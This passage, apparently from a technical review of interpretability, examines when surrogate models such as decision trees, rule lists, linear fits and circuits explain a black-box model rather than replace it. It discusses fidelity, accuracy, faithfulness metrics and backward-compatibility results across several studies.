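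The tree also completed at least 22 episodes that the network did not. An operator who studied the tree in those episodes would see the grid survive and would not learn that the network had failed.

### Was the network compared fairly?

The 23% gain does not show that a tree is a better kind of controller for this grid than a network. The network had trained for only 200,000 steps, and Dmitruka and Freivalds describe it as partially converged. At the end of training, its choices were still about as random as picking among four equally likely actions (an entropy of about 1.40). They point out that the network can randomly pick a bad action when several actions have similar probabilities, while the students always choose the same action in the same state.

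Some of the gain may therefore come from removing the randomness, which doesn't require a tree. The obvious control is to run the same network on the same 100 episodes, always taking its most probable action. If its reward rose to about 5,600, the tree would still be readable, but it would not perform better than the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report this test.

We can't assume that having the power-grid network take its most probable action, instead of sampling, would favor it. Garrido-Merchán scored his networks both ways in the key-and-door grid world, where the best possible return is 0.81. Networks whose training he stopped early earned about 0.47 less, on average, when they took their most probable action than when they sampled. A half-trained power-grid network could behave the same way.

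A second useful control would be to always choose action 147. The tree and the forest must choose different actions in at least 15% of the test states, since their rates of agreement with the network differ by that much. Yet over 100 episodes they ran for a total of 472,802 and 472,804 steps, respectively. Perhaps both make the same few changes to the grid early on, after which their choices hardly matter. If a constant action did nearly as well, most of the tree would be unnecessary for control, and its success would be even weaker evidence that it had copied the network's policy.

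### A tree that lands better than its teacher

Similar questions apply to Ringer and Tokic's lunar-landing result, in which the tree averaged 233 and the network 149. They suggest that the network overfitted, which is possible, but a difference in randomness could also have contributed if the network sampled its actions. In a second version of the task, with a different network and continuous engine control, the tree scored 236 and the network 262, so copying a network into a tree does not reliably improve performance.

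Ringer and Tokic say that policies must be interpretable before people can trust them, which could be a reason either to replace a model or to explain it. Their method is clearly for replacement, because they judge each smaller tree by its return and its number of leaves. One of their tables also gives the trees' reward as a percentage of the teacher's. The tree that scored 233 would be at 156%, which makes sense as a measure of performance but not of how closely the tree resembles the teacher.

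The study's main pruning method tries to remove the least visited parts of the tree first. On the continuous lander, this reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, with an average reward of 206. A version with 126 leaves had scored only 164, so the smaller tree is the better choice to deploy. But the pruning rule is risky if the tree is meant to explain the network, because a rarely visited branch may describe what the network does in an emergency. The method deletes such a branch if the craft lands just as well without it, even if the branch described the network accurately.

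### Programs edited to beat their teacher

Garrido-Merchán goes further and edits the surrogate specifically to outperform its teacher. He begins with the question of what a trained network has learned, and ends by asking whether a readable program can match or surpass the network. The surrogates are programs in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical rules. At each step the agent follows the first rule whose conditions hold. In the key-and-door task, one of the finished programs reads roughly like this:

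- If there is a path to the goal, follow it.
- If you are standing on the key, pick it up.
- Otherwise, walk to the key.
- If you have the key and are next to the door, open it.
- If you have the key, walk to the door.

The first stage records the network's most probable action in every reachable state and fits a list of rules to these actions. The second stage does not use the network. It tries adding, removing or reordering rules, and keeps an edit only if it raises the exact return.

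When the networks were fully trained, the unedited programs already had the best possible return, so there was nothing to edit. When training was stopped early, the unedited programs were worse than the sampling network in 10 of 15 cases. After at most two edits, all 15 programs beat their networks and reached the goal in every episode, and 14 had the best possible return.

The edited programs are excellent replacements. They are short, and because the world is so small, their returns are calculated exactly rather than estimated from a sample.

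They explain much less about the networks. The average early-stopped network reached the goal in only about 70% of episodes when it took its most probable action. Someone who read the edited program as a description of that network would expect the network to succeed every time. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that the result is "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone".

But most of the mismatch existed before the editing. The unedited programs disagreed with the networks in 29.2% of the networks' states, and the edits raised this to 31.5%.

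The vocabulary of the rules is also a problem. "Walk to the key" is a single step in the program because Garrido-Merchán wrote a shortest-path search procedure for the rules to use. In a related task, this helped a program learned on an 8-by-8 grid succeed every time on a 16-by-16 grid, where trees that used absolute coordinates failed completely. But the network may not search for paths at all, so the rule could correctly predict where the network will go and still misdescribe how it decides.

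The edits may explain more than the finished program does. In a small test, Garrido-Merchán asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to diagnose three of the unedited programs. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key had an extra condition about the door, which left an agent without the key stuck beside the door. Its four proposed edits all raised the return and brought the three programs to the best possible score.

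We can't tell from the program alone whether the network gets stuck there too. If it does, the unedited rule correctly explained a real fault, and the edit removed that explanation. If it doesn't, the fault arose in copying, and the edit may have made the program more faithful to the network. Garrido-Merchán recorded the network's action in every state, so he could check what the network does wherever an edit changes the program's action. Where the network takes the old action, the edit has located a mistake in the network.

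## What a copy must match to count as an explanation

Choosing to explain a model rather than replace it leaves another choice open, because people want explanations to match at least four different things. For the emergency department's network, they are:

| What the explanation must match | Example question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs | What urgency level will it give this patient? | Fidelity over a stated set of inputs |
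| The causes of those outputs | What makes it rank her so low? | Change one thing in the input or inside the network, and compare the effect with the one the explanation predicts |
| The structure of the task | Which patients really are urgent? | Accuracy on true outcomes, compared with a simple model fitted directly to them |
| A person's ability to predict the network | Will a nurse know when it is about to underrate someone? | How often people who have the explanation correctly predict the network's output for new patients |

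Fidelity is usually the easiest of these to measure, so people are tempted to report it whatever their target. But a copy can match a network's outputs without matching their causes. The power-grid tree, for example, usually chose the same action as the network but relied on different inputs.

### A faithful copy that predicts badly

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how far the first and third targets can diverge. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. For comparison, a second linear model learned directly from the actual costs. The scores are R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for. For a network f and a surrogate g, fidelity is

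λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, meaning it reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. On the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, the direct linear model 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67. The surrogate therefore predicted costs less accurately than a linear model fitted without using the network.

The network's advantage over the direct linear model is only 0.09, and the surrogate leaves out 8% of the variation in the network's output. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 can therefore miss all of that advantage. For example, if costs jump only for people who both smoke and are obese, a linear model can add a charge for smoking and another for obesity, but not one for the combination.

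That explains why the surrogate can't match the network, but not why it does worse than the direct linear model. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same records used for scoring, the surrogate can do worse only when the network's errors follow a linear pattern, such as underestimating costs by more for older patients. The surrogate copies this pattern, which the direct model avoids. Here the pattern would have to account for 0.11 of the network's total error of 0.13. That seems like a lot, so some of the drop may come from fitting the models on some records and scoring them on others.

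Eshbaugh writes that high-fidelity surrogates fall below linear baselines in several cases, but the paper's tables show only one, the insurance data. In a synthetic task built on the curve y = x sin x, the network scored 0.98 and both linear models scored about zero. The surrogate's fidelity was also about zero, which gave no reason to trust it.

A third experiment, on California house prices, is more worrying because fidelity stayed about the same even where the surrogate became more accurate than the network. The network was trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth, which the network had not seen. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the top tenth it was 0.086 smaller, because the network's error had risen from 0.519 to 0.927.

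The insurance surrogate can still be a good description of the network's outputs, but it becomes misleading when an analyst reads its coefficients as findings about what drives insurance costs.

### Which inputs should the copy match?

Even someone who cares only about outputs has to decide on which inputs the copy should match the model. In Burger's synthetic experiment, averaging over the whole neighborhood hid the larger errors near the point each surrogate was meant to explain, because only 4.3% of the test inputs fell in the innermost region and 78.3% fell in the outermost.

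Burger also compared each surrogate with a constant guess, using the skill score 1 − D(surrogate)/D(constant), where D is the average squared disagreement with the network. Skill averaged 0.742 over the neighborhood and 0.258 near the point. The score near the point is the relevant one for anyone using the explanation for a borderline case.

The test inputs may also be impossible. LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions, generates variations of an input, queries the black box about each one and fits a linear model that gives the closest variations the most weight. When Burger generated variations of census records by adding random noise to five numerical features, about 73% broke a physical constraint, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but drawing from similar real records avoided the problem.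 LIME's own generator broke the constraints in only 0.2% of cases on a different set of six features, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data. Strange inputs also matter less if the question is how the model handles them.

Two surrogates can match a model's outputs equally well but differ in which feature has the largest coefficient for the same decision. In his last experiment, Burger fitted linear surrogates around each of 250 census records, then did so again after shuffling the features of the nearby records so that they no longer varied together. The surrogates' disagreement with the black box stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he only drew a new sample.

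### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers need access to a language model's learned numbers to examine its inside, and many companies keep those numbers private. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when findings about an open model also hold for a closed one. Unlike the surrogates discussed so far, the open models were not fitted to the closed models they stand in for, and they are black boxes themselves. The study measures several kinds of agreement on the same questions.

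The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For predictions, the researchers compared the models' log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no). For attributions, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds moved. For mechanisms, they looked inside the open models at attention (how much weight a model gives to each part of the text) and at how the model's final internal representation changed after a deletion. Agreement is the squared correlation between two models, where 1 is perfect:

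| What the researchers compared | Pairs of models | Median agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Open and closed | 0.669 |
| Attributions | Open and closed | 0.404 |
| Average attention | Open and open | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change | Open and open | 0.843 |
| Alignment of the internal change with the answer | Open and open | 0.201 |

The last two rows help explain the low agreement on attributions. If Δz is the change in the internal representation and v is the direction that separates "yes" from "no", the effect of deleting a sentence is

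Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

The models were similar in how much a deletion changed the representation, but not in how far it moved the representation toward one answer or the other. Attention was even less informative, as one model's attention had a squared correlation of only about 0.002 with another's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models with matching predictions or matching mechanisms need not have matching attributions.

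Across all eleven models, median agreement was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. The gap was much smaller when questions were separated by their correct answer, with medians of 0.498 and 0.428 for "yes" questions and 0.407 and 0.429 for "no" questions. Much of the agreement on predictions therefore came from models getting the same questions right, which is the shared competence that Stanton and colleagues found in image classifiers.

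When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed much more than predictions did. But that selection narrows the range of the two models' log-odds, which can by itself lower the correlation between them, and the researchers present the result only as a diagnostic. The study supports checking attributions separately from predictions, but it doesn't establish that models generally agree on answers more than on reasons.

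A stand-in can still be useful for some questions. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. In the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and picking a sentence by word overlap was right 63% of the time. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. An auditor can sort the questions into these groups using the open model alone, but checking the success rate requires log-probabilities from the closed model. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't provide log-probabilities.

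### Testing a claim about the inside

Deleting a sentence from the input shows whether that sentence matters, but to test a claim about what happens inside the model, researchers have to change something inside it.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate causes inside language models, gives a good example. Suppose we think that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and that we have found where it stores the carry. We run it on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and on 30 + 47, which doesn't. Then we rerun the first sum, but overwrite the suspected location with its contents from the second. If we are right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The share of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

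The rule "add the two numbers" has perfect fidelity to any model that adds correctly, but it predicts nothing about this experiment because it accounts for the model's outputs without identifying what causes them.

Mueller and colleagues drop every example in which the model answers either of the original questions incorrectly. A high score is therefore evidence only about how the model succeeds, though they suggest the work could be extended to failures.

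### Two goals for a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a task. In a much-studied task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the model, which means replacing its signals, and measure how strongly the circuit still favors "Mary" over "John". They call the result faithfulness.

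Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score depends heavily on details of the test. A published circuit for the names task in GPT-2, a small early language model, originally recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Other reasonable ablation methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

The choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit must perform. Suppose a model has to choose which name comes next in a sentence. If researchers replace the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, they also remove the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. If they use averages over similar sentences, that information survives and the circuit only has to choose between names. Neither choice is wrong, but they call for different circuits.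 Miller and colleagues also showed this in tiny models with known programs. Three discovery methods had appeared to miss parts of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

Mueller and colleagues identified another ambiguity, which closely resembles Zhou's. Researchers use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit does the task and for how closely it matches the full model. The usual formula is

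f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the average margin in favor of the correct answer, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit with f = 1 has the full model's margin, and one with f = 1.5 favors the correct answer more strongly than the model does. The second circuit is better at the task. As a description of the model, it is as far off as a circuit with f = 0.5.

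They therefore use two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of connections that a circuit keeps:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards performance, so higher scores are better. The best score on the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid and recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including unwanted behavior.

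The choice of score affects which method wins. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used both scores. An approach that filtered out connections with unstable effects did especially well on CMD, while a combination of several discovery methods had the strongest CPR. On the names task in GPT-2, the combination scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD. It must have produced one set of circuits that do the task well and another that match the model, because if f averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43.

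*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying components that hurt performance, because including them lowers f. This objection is fair if the goal is to list influential components, but if the circuit is supposed to behave like the model, a margin far below the model's is a defect.

### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

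CMD uses the average margin, so a circuit can do well on it and still differ from the model on individual prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked separately whether circuits reproduce a model's right and wrong answers. On the names task, with averages as replacement signals, four circuits for GPT-2 matched 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The best-known circuit, identified by hand, had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. The test allowed only two answers, so this circuit gave the correct name on the other 84.8% of prompts the model got wrong.

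The copy models the task better than it models GPT-2, so it would be a poor tool for finding out why GPT-2 picks the wrong name.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted parts that would make the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors. They added 63, each an attention head (a component that moves information between words) at a particular position. On new prompts, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. The new prompts included 225 errors among 26,000 examples, so the larger circuit reproduced about 137 more errors and about 106 fewer correct answers. Overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, although the larger circuit reproduces most of the model's errors and the original reproduces very few.

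Not every circuit has this problem. On a task about completing Python documentation, one automatically discovered circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Giving errors more weight during discovery only partly solves the problem. On the names task, raising their weight to half of the total increased the average share of reproduced errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but reduced agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

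Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can at least identify the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size from four discovery methods on four language-model tasks. The more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They attribute this to ablation, which gives the remaining components unfamiliar inputs that some circuits happen to handle better than others. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the faithfulness ranking in 96 of 100 such pairs, which they had selected for this test.

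This is good evidence that ablation distorts the comparison, but weaker evidence about which circuit has the right mechanism. Geng and colleagues also used ablation to decide which circuit was "better". Their faithfulness score compares the full probabilities of the answers, while their test of behavior depends mainly on the final answer, so the two can disagree even without distortion. In one task, completing a year so that it comes after another year, they counted any valid year as correct, whether or not the model would have given it. That task has the highest rate of wrong choices among the four, at 53.4% in a separate experiment that used zeros as replacement signals. The figure therefore does not separate doing the task from matching the model.

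A model may also barely depend on a faithful circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that other components may compensate when researchers remove a circuit, so it adds a test of how much removal harms the full model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit analysis, scores circuits on six measures because a single faithfulness score can reverse the ranking of methods.

### Helping someone predict the model

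An account of a model's internals could be correct and still not help the reader. To find out whether it helps, we have to ask the reader to predict what the model will do. The cart-pole user study described earlier tested only whether people could follow a tree. Someone who follows a tree perfectly will still mispredict the network wherever the two disagree.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly in *Pando*, using language models instead of human readers. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following hidden decision trees, each using one to four of ten input fields. Some models also learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned no explanations, and some learned to cite fields that played no part. The predictor, also a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool,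 and had to predict the others.

When the models' explanations of their own behavior were correct, reading them worked at least as well as using any tool that examined the models' internals. When the explanations were missing or false, tools based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each field, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Circuit tracing and several other methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores tracked which fields decided the outcome, while the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input.

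A method designed to reveal internal causes may not help a reader predict the model's behavior at all, and a single truthful sentence may be enough without any access to the model's internals. The result might differ for human readers, who could learn more or less from a circuit diagram than a language model does. The setup also favors tools that score individual fields, since each hidden rule depends on only a few fields.

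### Can a partly false copy explain?

A surrogate usually gets some outputs wrong and computes the rest in its own way. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, and others object that such a copy misdescribes the original and therefore cannot explain it. (Her case for replacing black boxes altogether is a separate matter.) Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it roughly as follows:

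1. The surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates don't provide significant understanding of black boxes.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because scientists learn a lot from models that are partly false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that gas molecules do not attract each other. They do, but someone who learns the law still understands part of why pressure rises with temperature.

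Idealizations are deliberate falsehoods that make a model simple enough to grasp. Setting a factor to zero can also signal that it hardly matters, and removing real influences can make one pattern stand out. Biologists who study why vampire bats share food, for example, use models with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models have the same benefits.

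Loan decisions, which Fleisher also uses as an illustration, are a good test for both sides. Suppose a bank's network decides on loans, and a surrogate consists of one rule: refuse anyone who earns less than $40,000. The rule matches the network on 950 of 1,000 past applications. An applicant who earns $38,000 is refused, and the bank tells her that her income was too low. Here are two networks that would fit these facts:

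- Network A relies on income and makes small adjustments for debt.
- Network B ignores income and refuses people from certain neighborhoods, where most applicants happen to earn less than $40,000.

The bank can resubmit her application with an income of $42,000 and everything else unchanged. Network A approves it and network B refuses it. For network A, the rule is an idealization of the kind Fleisher defends, since it leaves out a factor that rarely matters and correctly identifies what would have changed the decision. Rudin's objection succeeds for network B, because there the rule is a rationalization that hides a practice the applicant might want to challenge.

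Fidelity is 95% in both cases, so it can't settle the dispute. Fleisher's own account of explanation suggests a test that can, since he requires an explanation to carry information about causal patterns, meaning what would change if we changed something else. His reply therefore shows that imperfect fidelity doesn't rule out understanding, but a surrogate counts as an idealization only if it gets the relevant causes right.

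Physicists who use the gas law know that molecules interact and when they can ignore this, but a person who fits a surrogate usually doesn't know whether an omitted feature matters. Fleisher replies that scientists are in roughly the same position with any complex system, and that we trust their models because they predict well and have other theoretical virtues. But the bank, unlike a climate scientist, can rerun the network on any application it likes, so it has little excuse for relying on a fidelity score instead of testing the rule's causal claim directly.

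LIME does some of this testing because it queries the network about altered applications, but the result depends on how it alters them. The surrogate can't separate the effects of income and neighborhood if they always change together, but changing them independently will produce some unrealistic applicants. Burger found that the top-ranked feature can change with the sample, which is a reason to run LIME more than once before giving anyone its explanation.

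The 50 applications on which the rule and the network disagree are a harder case for Fleisher. Suppose an applicant earns $55,000 and network A refuses her because of her large debts. Under the rule, she would have been approved, so the rule can't explain her refusal. It may still give a regulator a fair picture of how the bank treats most applicants. But Fleisher himself says an explanation owed to a person must be true about what drove the decision. For her, that means a surrogate fitted and checked around her application.

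Resubmitting applications does not reveal how either network works inside. An applicant may not need to know this, but an engineer who has to stop network B from using neighborhoods probably does. The surrogate reaches its answers in a different way, which seriously limits its use to the engineer.

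## Whether one model can serve both purposes

The engineer who has to repair the bank's network needs a true account of how it works, while the bank may only want a readable model that makes good loan decisions. It would save work if one surrogate could do both jobs. Zhou and Bewley argue that a team has to choose, because there is "no coherent halfway point" between the two goals, as Bewley puts it. The argument runs as follows:

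1. The black box makes errors.
2. When it makes an error, a surrogate can copy the error or correct it, but not both.
3. Someone who wants a replacement benefits only from the correction, and someone who wants an explanation benefits only from the copy.
4. So a score that rewards both fidelity and accuracy is the right score for neither.

Errors are easy to find in practice. The four networks that *NN2Rules* converts into rules are wrong in 1.2% to 35.3% of test cases. An agent's equivalent of an error is an action that lowers its return. Bewley says that a surrogate can't be perfect on both fidelity and task performance unless the black box is a perfect and unique solution to the task, but the solution doesn't need to be unique. If the left and right exits of a corridor are equally good and a network goes left, a copy that also goes left is both faithful and optimal.

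A surrogate gives one answer per case, so it can't both copy an error and correct it. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, so it was only about 85% accurate. They then trained an identical network on the first one's answers to a much larger set of images. The second network agreed with the first on over 99% of test images, and so was no more accurate.

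The claim that each use needs only accuracy or only fidelity is more doubtful. Fidelity can help a team that cares only about accuracy. Stanton and colleagues argue that when a teacher is much better than the student would be on its own, copying the teacher more closely is the most obvious way to improve the student. But such a team can give up fidelity when it stops helping. When Stanton and colleagues used a group of five networks as the teacher, the ways of generating extra training images that produced the most accurate students did not produce the most faithful ones. Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to teachers' outputs before language models learned from them. The students needed a competent teacher but didn't need to match it exactly. A little noise lowered one student's mathematics score by 3.6%, while a lot of noise took another student's score from 55.9% to 5.9%.

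Someone who wants to explain a network also needs the correct answers, to find out where the network goes wrong. But the test data can provide those answers, so the surrogate doesn't have to reproduce them.

### What a blended score rewards

Suppose a team ranks surrogates by a weighted average of fidelity and accuracy:

S = wF + (1 − w)a_R

With two classes, we can substitute the earlier expressions for F and a_R. As before, c is the share of cases in which the surrogate corrects the network, and s is the share in which it spoils a right answer. Apart from a constant, the score is

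(1 − 2w)c − s

If w, the weight on fidelity, is below one half, every correction raises the score, so a flexible enough surrogate does best by correcting all the errors, and if w is above one half, it does best by copying them all. At exactly one half, corrections don't change the score. For the network that is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, a perfect copy has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%, while a surrogate that is right about everyone has a fidelity of 90% and an accuracy of 100%. Both average 95%, so the score can't distinguish a perfect copy from a perfect replacement.

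A blended loss on probabilities does have a halfway point, but not a useful one. Stanton and colleagues describe a standard loss for training a student network:

L = α · L_true + (1 − α) · L_teacher

The first term penalizes departures from the true label, and the second penalizes departures from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose α is 0.5 and the network gives the elderly woman with the infection a 20% probability of being urgent, when her true label is urgent. If both terms are ordinary cross-entropies, the best output for her is 60%. That is too low as a prediction, and it misstates the network's 20%.

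The loss can still be a good way to train an accurate student, as long as the team chooses α by testing accuracy alone. Stanton and colleagues were studying fidelity, so they set α to zero in their main experiments to keep the true labels from affecting the result. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) uses a two-part objective for agents. One part measures the advantage of the surrogate's actions relative to an expert's, and the other measures the distance between the two policies. The data come from the expert's episodes, so staying close to the expert probably keeps the surrogate in states where the data are informative. The argument against a halfway point applies only to the score used to decide which surrogate to keep, so a team can still train with two terms.

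A project can also report several measures, since the earlier formula for c requires fidelity and both accuracies as separate figures. Zhou would drop accuracy altogether when the goal is explanation. That is stricter than necessary, because a surrogate that is more accurate than its network must fail to reproduce some of the network's errors, and a reader should know that.

Each measure needs to support its own claim. Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to rate their trust in a decision tree that played MsPacman. They chose the tree partly because it outperformed the network it came from. That choice makes sense for studying whether people would trust the tree as a player, but it would be a poor one for studying trust in the network, because a tree that plays better than the network must also play differently.

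### When the copy is exact

A surrogate that always gives the same answer as the network is equally accurate, so a team that can build one may not have to choose between replacing the network and explaining it. *NN2Rules* builds such surrogates for small networks with categorical inputs. It relies on each unit in these networks outputting either zero or a weighted sum, depending on the inputs.

In the paper's illustration, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Let r be 1 for a red tomato and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 for a medium or big one and 0 otherwise. The network's two hidden units simplify to

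h₁ = max(0, 3r + m − 3)

h₂ = max(0, r + m − 1)

and the network answers "ripe" when h₁ + h₂ is at least 1. Both units are 1 when r and m are both 1, and both are 0 otherwise. The whole network is therefore equivalent to the rule "ripe if red and not small". For larger networks, the method works out the conditions under which each unit is active, one layer at a time, and combines them.

The difficulty is size. The networks in the experiments had only nine hidden units, but the exact list for predicting income from census data had 12,802 rules for the positive answer alone. That is about seven times as many as it would take to list every distinct positive case in the training data. To make the lists shorter, the researchers kept only rules that applied to at least one training record:

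| Task | Network's accuracy | Rules in exact list | Rules after pruning | Fidelity after pruning | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.4% | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 98.8% | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 96.2% | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The paper concludes that people can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. That seems fair for income, although 553 rules is still a lot to read. For cars, removing 19 rules left a list that reproduces only about half of the network's errors. The percentages are consistent with 13 errors in the car data and 32 in the nursery data, so a few cases make a large difference. On contraception, pruning the exact copy made it slightly more accurate than the network, at 65.4%, but it then described the network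 less faithfully.

Exact conversion also works for some agents. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) turns a network that always takes its most probable action into a tree that takes the same action in every possible state. The tree splits wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, then wherever a different action becomes the most probable. A branch ends when only one action is possible.

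The network stays in control, and the tree is used to check it. Because the two are equivalent, a proof about the tree is also a proof about the network, which was not true of VIPER's trees. Checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network for mountain car, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. But each test in the tree uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, so even a small tree would be hard for a person to follow. The trees can also grow quickly. By the paper's bound, doubling the width of two hidden layers can multiply the number of nodes by 16 for mountain car, which has two inputs, and by 256 for cart-pole, which has four.

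An exact copy of the network repeats all of its errors. It can still both explain and replace the network if it is short enough to read and the network is accurate enough to use. A team that wants better decisions than the network's has to change the copy's rules, which then no longer describe the network.

### A replacement that behaves as people expect

People who have worked with a black box for years may want its replacement to behave in a familiar way. Fidelity to the black box therefore seems valuable even when nobody wants an explanation.

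Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) with a game in which people decided whether objects were defective. A simulated assistant called Marvin made recommendations that were right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they chose to have the right answer computed instead. To do well, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

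After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. The players' scores improved if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they scored lower than players whose Marvin had never been updated, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The players benefited when Marvin continued to give right answers where it had done so before. Bansal and colleagues therefore measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, or 1 − s/a_N in the earlier notation. A surrogate that corrects all of the network's errors and keeps all of its correct answers has perfect compatibility, even though its fidelity is below 100%.

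They also compared ways of training for compatibility on three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. One method gave extra weight to the true answer wherever the old model had been right. Another rewarded the new model for imitating the old one's probabilities, including its mistakes. The first method gave a better combination of performance and compatibility on all three tasks. Familiarity with the old model is therefore a poor reason to preserve its mistakes, though it is a good reason to avoid new ones.

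Copying the network's errors might be better in one case, when staff already correct for them. If nurses have learned to move elderly patients up the queue because the network underrates them, they could overcorrect when a replacement ranks those patients correctly. It might then be better to keep the error until the hospital tells the nurses about the change. The hospital would still judge the replacement by how well patients do, and fidelity to the network would matter only as far as it affected that.

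The same concern now arises with language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. On 164 programming problems, each update they compared caused 10 to 17 negative flips. They tested signals for predicting the flips, so that a system could send risky questions back to the old version. Some signals helped, but none was best for every task and update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that new errors can also disrupt other software that depends on a model's outputs.

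A team that wants to keep the network's right answers can limit how many the surrogate breaks instead of blending scores. The hospital can't work out from a weight of 0.3 on fidelity how many right answers it will lose. It could instead ask for the most accurate rules that break at most 1% of the network's right answers, and anyone could check whether a surrogate stays within that limit. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach by Xie and colleagues that caps the rate of negative flips at zero or a small constant, then relaxes the cap into a combined training loss.

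### Running the surrogate to test it

Bewley says when the goal is explanation, it should not even occur to us to deploy the surrogate as a policy. This is good advice about putting a surrogate into service, but it goes too far if it also rules out running one in a simulator. Two of his own measures, F_W and occupancy divergence, require the states the surrogate reaches when in control.

Running the surrogate can also reveal differences that a state-by-state comparison misses. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pendulum tree, for example, looked like a close copy until it was in control. *ReShap*, from 2026, still defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the two policies choose the same action. If a tree scores 99% on this measure and its disagreements are independent, it has only a 37% chance of matching the network's action at all 100 steps of a 100-step run (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

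Whether it matters how the surrogate tree would drive on its own depends on what the tree is supposed to explain. An analyst who wants to know why the network brakes in a given situation only needs the tree to be right in that situation, not in what follows. But to predict where the car will be in ten seconds, the analyst has to let the tree drive for those ten seconds.

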